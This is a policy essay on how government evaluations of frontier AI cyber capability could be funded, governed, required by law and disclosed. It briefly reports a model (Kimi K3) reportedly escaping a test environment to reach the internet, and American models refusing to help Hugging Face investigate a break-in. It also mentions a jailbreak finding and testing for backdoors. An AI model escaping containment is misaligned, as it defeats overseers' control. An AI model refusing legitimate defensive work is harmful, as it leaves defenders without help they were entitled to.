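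**Fees paid to a public agency** work for medicines. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their applications, and they can't turn to a more lenient American regulator instead. CAISI could charge AI developers similarly, though it would probably need permission from Congress to keep the money. No single company could dismiss CAISI as its evaluator. But an agency that depends on fees may face pressure from the whole industry to work quickly, and while testing remains voluntary, a developer can avoid the fee by declining to be tested.

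**Government contracts** remove the developer from the decision and let officials ask for tests that no company would commission. But if officials want American models to look safe, an evaluator that finds otherwise may worry about losing its next contract. The workload can also outgrow the budget. A fixed $10 million would provide about $830,000 for each of 12 models, but about $420,000 for each of 24.

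**Philanthropy** lets evaluators work without money from developers or governments. It suits work that no client would order, such as a public study of whether existing tests can be trusted. But donors have interests too, and some may own shares in AI companies. Others give because they fear AI, and an evaluator that depends on them might hesitate to report that a model is less dangerous than expected.

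Donations would be particularly useful for checking evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good the audits are. A charity that paid to recheck some evaluations wouldn't have to fund them all, and its grant wouldn't need to grow as quickly as the number of models.

For routine cyber tests, a pooled levy seems the best of the five funding options, if someone independent of the developers assigns the work. Its revenue grows with the number of models and doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress. Government contracts are better for tests that use classified attack methods.

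### An industry-funded standards body

The leading proposal for a pool came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who called on 14 July 2026 for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

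In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that industry should provide most of the money for the body he proposes, because the body would need excellent staff and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class", regardless of the model's country of origin or whether its weights are open.

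At first, developers would volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

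Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release from the agency's first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

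The Trump administration considered its own version, an independent regulator with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, which would have put the regulator under the SEC. The SEC was a plausible choice because, as Kahn notes, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them.

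That plan stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch their own body by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

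*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned authority that would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Its working group hadn't decided whether it should also run tests. Some members thought CAISSI lacked the resources to do enough, but they hadn't agreed how the two bodies would divide the work. Stan also reports that nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers.

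The White House may now let AI companies form a self-regulatory body. Its September Accord with six companies encourages them to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts that Jay Clayton will give the six an "implicit green light" to form such a body. Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force and used to chair the SEC, where he oversaw FINRA. The administration hasn't announced a decision.

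### The case for it

If the six companies each paid $14 million a year, they would cover the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISSI needs. The body could also pay private-sector salaries.

The companies already employ many of the people who know how to test these models, and could lend some of them. A private body could also replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for the next government appropriation. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems aren't suited to finding the risks of highly capable models or judging developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

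Politics is another reason. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything that resembles licensing, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but suspects that it may be the closest thing to regulation the current administration will accept.

### The case against it

If industry funded the evaluating body, developers would control the measuring. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that such a body "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured." Competition between members might limit this problem, because Google has no reason to help OpenAI hide a bad result. But all the members would gain from an easy threshold, and from rules that were cheap for them and expensive for smaller rivals.

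Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations. That may spare them some work, but it could also let others write rules that later apply to them. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Competitors who jointly set market rules also risk breaking antitrust law, particularly if, as Hassabis suggests, their body could coordinate a slowdown in development.

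FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consulting firm SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

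FINRA at least has SEC oversight and thousands of member firms, so a small group can't easily dominate it. The developers' planned authority would begin with a few very large members and no government supervisor. Without a supervisor, it would resemble a trade association more than it does FINRA.

### Safeguards

Public supervision matters most. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. A supervisor would need the power to reject weak standards and order new tests. The SEC understands self-regulation but not cyber ranges, so it would need technical help from CAISSI. Frazier also asks whether a self-regulatory body of this kind could survive constitutional scrutiny, which Congress would have to consider before giving a private organisation power to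 keep models off the market.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits to check whether companies have met the standards. A fixed date would help, because if testing becomes compulsory only when the body says its tests are ready, members who dislike the idea could keep finding reasons to wait.

Reserving board seats for the public is a weaker safeguard. FINRA must have more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members' own interests can shift over time. They propose dividing the funding by task instead. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and model access together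 for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

This plan is more convincing than one that relies on a balanced board, because a developer that pays for a cyber range has less influence over the result than one that helps choose the pass mark. But it leaves open who would pay the evaluators. The levy could fund them if the supervisor, not the companies, assigned the work.

Nguyen would also widen the membership to include banks and health companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These new members could publicly object when the body rejected their advice, or take the dispute to a government overseer. Banks would be especially useful. They buy models and suffer when hackers get in, so they have good reason to want strict tests.

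CAISSI could check the body's work by repeating a sample of its runs. Repeating a fifth of the 123 main ExploitBench runs on Mythos Preview would cost about $5,000 in model usage. Staff time would cost more, but still much less than repeating every test. CAISSI would need the same version of the model the evaluator used, and the right to choose which runs to repeat without telling the developer or the evaluator in advance.

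## Which decisions can the results inform, and who should see them?

Test results are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them in time. An official deciding whether to delay a model's release needs different measurements from one deciding how fast hospitals should install patches. Governments and companies made several such decisions in 2026, but a government test was rarely the main reason.

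### Delaying or staging a release

Anyone deciding whether to delay a model's release needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards work in the version for sale. A model that is dangerous without safeguards may still be fit for sale, perhaps to vetted customers first, if its safeguards are strong.

The clearest case of test results changing a release came in April, when Anthropic decided, based on its own tests, not to put Mythos Preview on general sale.

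In *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, five senators describe the US government's main intervention. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

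The department cited a security concern that it didn't disclose. According to the senators, it was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. If so, a test result did change the decision, but it concerned safeguards, which a developer can often repair. Before taking a model off the market for this reason, officials should know how many attempts the jailbreak needs, what it lets a user do, and whether it works on rival models, since suspending one product achieves little if a competitor's has the same weakness.

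The senators asked how the administration distinguishes isolated jailbreaks from capabilities that create unacceptable risk, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. A published answer would help developers decide what to test before launch.

UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before the launch, and the test had no visible effect on the model's release. OpenAI may still have considered the result. The test measured the model's skill when its cyber safeguards were off, but the launch also depended on how well those safeguards worked.

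### Giving defenders early access

For this decision, the most useful measurement is how many real flaws defenders can confirm and repair with the model's help. A high attack score is only a rough guide, since a new model can be much better than its predecessor at attacking flaws but barely better at repairing them.

Project Glasswing is the main real example of test results informing a decision. Anthropic gave defenders the model first because of its results, but those results couldn't show whether the defenders had enough people to make the repairs.

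A letter published by Representative Latta's office cites the Mythos findings and calls for a larger number of trusted defenders to have controlled access. It also asks for recommendations on whether and how the government should help confirm flaws, sort them by urgency and repair them.

The amount of work suggests that the lawmakers are right to ask. Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings by the time VulnCheck counted them. At a hypothetical rate of 100 findings a day across all the affected projects, checking them would take 230 working days, or about 11 months. Open-weight models might catch up before then. A government that arranges early access should therefore measure the rate of repair as well as the number of flaws found, and pay for more maintainers if repairs fall behind.

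### Ordering faster patching

An official setting a patching deadline needs to know how quickly an attacker can turn a published repair into an exploit. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) examined this for Firefox. The browser's developers can publish a repair in its public source code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code in the meantime can try to work out the flaw.

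GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000, a tenth of the reward Google offers for exploiting Chrome's engine.

The browser's developers would have to fix this problem by releasing updates sooner after they publish the repaired code, or by publishing the code later. Ordering users to patch faster wouldn't help, because they can't install an update that hasn't been released. Users' delays are a separate problem, which officials can measure by comparing how long organisations take to install patches with how soon attacks begin.

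So far, most of the official response has been advice. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action, as Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. In December Britain's NCSC told all organisations to respond to the Zero Energy results. Both show that AI capability influences government advice, but neither obliges a company to patch anything.

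Strict deadlines would also have drawbacks. If every patch is urgent, staff still have to choose which to install first. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and cites a report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

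Tests could help them choose. A government centre could have an open-weight model try to exploit the flaws fixed by the 100 most important patches each month, then put the patches for the flaws it exploited at the top of the list. At the Firefox price, this would cost about $1.2 million a year, although the cost may differ for other software. A failed attempt wouldn't show that a patch could wait, because a stronger model might succeed.

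### Buying models for government

An agency buying a model needs to know whether the model does its job reliably, keeps confidential data safe and stays within its task. The best result from several attempts is weak evidence of any of these. Suppose a model checks an agency's software every night and has a 99% chance of doing it correctly each time. If each night's result is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. The agency therefore has to plan for failures even with a model that would look excellent on most benchmarks.

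*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the campaign group ARI, proposes that developers should have to complete a pre-release evaluation and get approval for release before they can win federal contracts. The government could impose this condition sooner than it could pass a licensing law, because a buyer can set conditions. But it would have no effect on developers that don't sell to the government, including most makers of foreign open-weight models. It would also put pressure on the tester to clear models that agencies wanted to buy.

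The best-known American purchasing dispute of 2026, between the Department of War and Anthropic, was about military use of the company's models, not a test result. Published tests may have had more influence on private buyers. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) credits CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models with helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, but does not say how many changed their plans.

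### Responding to foreign open-weight models

Governments cannot recall an open-weight model, but they can keep it off their own computers, warn companies about it and help defenders prepare. Each response needs different evidence. A ban on official use depends partly on whether the model contains backdoors or other hidden behaviour, which NIST says CAISI should look for in foreign systems. A warning to companies depends mainly on how well the model can carry out attacks, whether it refuses harmful requests, and how far it is behind the best private models.

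CAISI has published several assessments that can inform policy decisions. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading American models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found a large gap in cyber capability, but also that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Those findings supported warning small companies more than imposing emergency restrictions.

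It is hard to identify a decision that the Kimi K3 assessment changed. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the assessment in August when he asked the Commerce Department how it would limit the risk from such models. He also cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the internet.

#### How much time can a restriction buy?

If criminals can't use a private American model, they have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the length of that wait in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability, scored about as well as the best private models had six to seven months earlier.

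Other estimates vary with the test. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, known as ranges. The institute considers the second figure weaker evidence because it tested fewer ranges than tasks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability.

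| Open-weight model | What the comparison measures | Lag behind private models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Newer simulated networks | About 5 months (June model to November weights) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

The Mythos case fits these figures. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos Preview's successor. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders roughly seven months.

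Whether the lag between a restricted model and a comparable open-weight model gives defenders enough time depends on how quickly they work. Suppose a software maker takes 60 days to find and repair a flaw with the restricted model, and a hospital takes another 100 days to install the patch. The hospital would finish about three weeks before the open-weight model appears if the lag is six months, but more than five weeks after it appears if the lag is four months.

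Restricting one model can delay misuse by roughly the length of the lag at most. The restriction helps less if another company sells a similar model, or if safeguards would have stopped most misuse anyway. The June suspension of Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so it could have delayed misuse by no more than that unless defenders or Anthropic used the time to fix something.

Uren argues that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That is a good argument against plans that depend on keeping a capability secret for years, but a few months can still help defenders who have access to the model and the staff to use it.

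Senator Gillibrand and her colleagues worry that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. They point out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, though this reflects what investors expected rather than how many customers switched. Their stronger example is that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused to help. Restrictions and safeguards that block defenders can therefore reduce the benefit of the extra time.

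### Requiring tests by law

A law that requires testing needs measurements that a developer can challenge and another evaluator can repeat. A repeatable exploit test comes much closer to this standard than an estimate of the harm a model would cause.

#### The Senate bill of 29 September

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a vote if nobody objects. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within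 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and one objection was enough to block the bill. He said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of different state laws, stressed competition with China, and warned against legislating hastily.

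Warner replied that he had reduced the bill to its essentials and hadn't met a senator of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored it, doubted that companies preparing for enormous share sales would put safety ahead of their value. Compulsory testing also has some Republican support. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for it the same day on national security grounds.

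Cruz's concern about authority is a reason to add a fast appeal and published criteria to compulsory tests, because the June suspension showed how much damage one unexplained order can do. His point about China is weaker for a 45-day review than for a long one, although 45 days is still a substantial part of a six- or seven-month lead.

By contrast, a bill that Warner introduced in July would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The minimum fine comes to about $37 million a year, which a large developer might simply pay. The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) also covers models that somebody could modify to become dangerous, which matters for open-weight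 models because users can retrain them.

Other proposals divide the work differently. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

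Congress may be more divided over state laws than over the tests. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for mandatory independent evaluations in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The coalition opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Cruz wants a federal standard partly to deal with those state laws.

#### A legal duty needs testers

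The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in a different framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but give it no power to block the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity.

The same problem could affect Warner's 45-day period. If developers submitted 12 models a year, the testers would be reviewing an average of about 1.5 models at a time (12 × 45 ÷ 365), and three or four when companies launched close together. If the government couldn't staff that work, it would have to delay safe models or let untested ones through.

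Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, focused on this problem in a 13 October letter to the White House, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. They asked the administration to give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently, and qualified outside evaluators to add to that work.

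Cantwell would go further, having proposed compulsory safety standards and continuous independent testing a week earlier (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she criticised proposals to move fast and let companies certify themselves, and said the urgent task was to agree on the right layers of security. Another speaker quoted there said government should do the testing before release, since it already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. Those specialists wouldn't help much with a test of browser exploits, but the national laboratories' secure facilities and computers might.

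The opposing view is that companies can do most of this themselves. After the White House meeting on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised a statement of principles in which the industry promised internal controls and both internal and external review. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that companies set their own rules, perhaps with some form of certification. Self-regulation would be quicker and would use the developers' expertise, but a company could still withdraw when a result threatened a launch.

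The capacity Cantwell and Rounds ask for in their letter would be useful whether testing stayed voluntary or became compulsory, which gives their proposal an advantage over both the bills and the industry's promises. The present evidence supports legally requiring developers to submit models and let the government publish a summary, but not banning every model above a fixed score, because nobody knows how closely scores predict harm.

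### Evidence from developers

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The agency also reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it.

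The companies had told the government about weaknesses their research had found, so the request didn't come from a government test. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

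An ordinary benchmark might have missed this discovery, because its tasks need known answers and nobody can write one for an undiscovered attack. Officials instead need to know which systems still use the affected method, how much computing power an attack would take, and how long it would take to replace the method. They also need a rule requiring developers to report such discoveries, because otherwise a company decides when the government finds out.

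Pausing the research would also have a drawback. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. If she is right, a pause in two American companies might mostly delay the people trying to find replacements.

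### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that it had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He argued that published findings help later researchers and give American developers better benchmarks. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow some findings to be kept secret.

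The centre did later publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. Both models are Chinese. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives the leading American models' results mainly as averages, so a reader can't tell from it how each one did.

Khanna wrote in August that CAISI had also reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan required it to evaluate the models for both and publish the results "as appropriate". He asked the Commerce Department to justify this and the reported blocking of model assessments.

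Security is a plausible reason to treat the two countries' models differently. Companies need to know about a model that anyone can download, and an American developer might share an unreleased model only if the government keeps the results confidential. But if a government publishes only the weaknesses of its rivals' models, readers will suspect that it chooses which results to publish for political reasons. The Kimi K3 assessment is more credible because a British institute shared responsibility for it.

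### What should stay secret?

A report might contain details that would directly help an attacker, such as a working exploit for an unpatched flaw or a jailbreak that still works. In cryptography, a skilled reader might work out where to look just from learning that a certain kind of attack exists. Evaluators also have to keep their test tasks secret, since developers could train a model on them. Military methods may need to stay classified for much longer.

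Publishing a score reveals much less. Criminals might learn from it which open-weight model is best at hacking, but they could find this out cheaply by testing the models themselves. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt on its practice network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hospital's two-person security team is much less likely to run its own tests, so it gains more from publication than criminals do.

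Publication also lets others find mistakes. Outside researchers who see only the government's conclusion can't check whether a benchmark had a loophole or whether the model stopped because it reached a token limit. A wrong result is especially harmful when an official uses it to suspend a product.

The last argument for openness is accountability. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry influence on its testing framework, which was still unreleased. Leading developers had already commented on a draft, so the secrecy kept the rules from the public and smaller competitors but not from the companies whose models the government would test.

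### Graded disclosure

A government doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. With graded disclosure, each group gets the information it can use, and the most dangerous details go to the fewest people. For a cyber evaluation, it could work like this:

| Who receives it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Scores with their uncertainty, the model version, the test conditions and whether safeguards were on | At release, or soon after |
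| Hospitals, banks and utilities | The kinds of attack that worked and the defences that stopped them | Before release, where possible |
| Makers of the affected software | Full details of flaws in their own products | Immediately |
| The model's developer | Transcripts, failed safeguards and jailbreaks | Immediately |
| Cleared officials and congressional committees | Everything, including classified tests | Immediately |

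Parts of this already exist. UK AISI publishes results, and the NCSC turns them into advice. The five senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted sharing of information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among their priorities for AI security. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence about threats with AI companies, and that vetting rules suit people who work with sensitive AI capabilities.

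Under graded disclosure, early warnings may go only to large companies, so the group that receives them needs published criteria for membership. Officials may also hide embarrassing results in the classified tier. To prevent this, the government could apply the same publication rules to American and foreign models. It could also require officials to give a written reason for each result they omit, and have a reviewer outside the testing agency check it.

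Secrecy should also be temporary where possible. An evaluator could publish the details of a flaw once most users had installed the patch, and release old test tasks when it replaced them. Until then, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, so that it could later prove nobody had altered the report. Anthropic did this for unpatched flaws in April.
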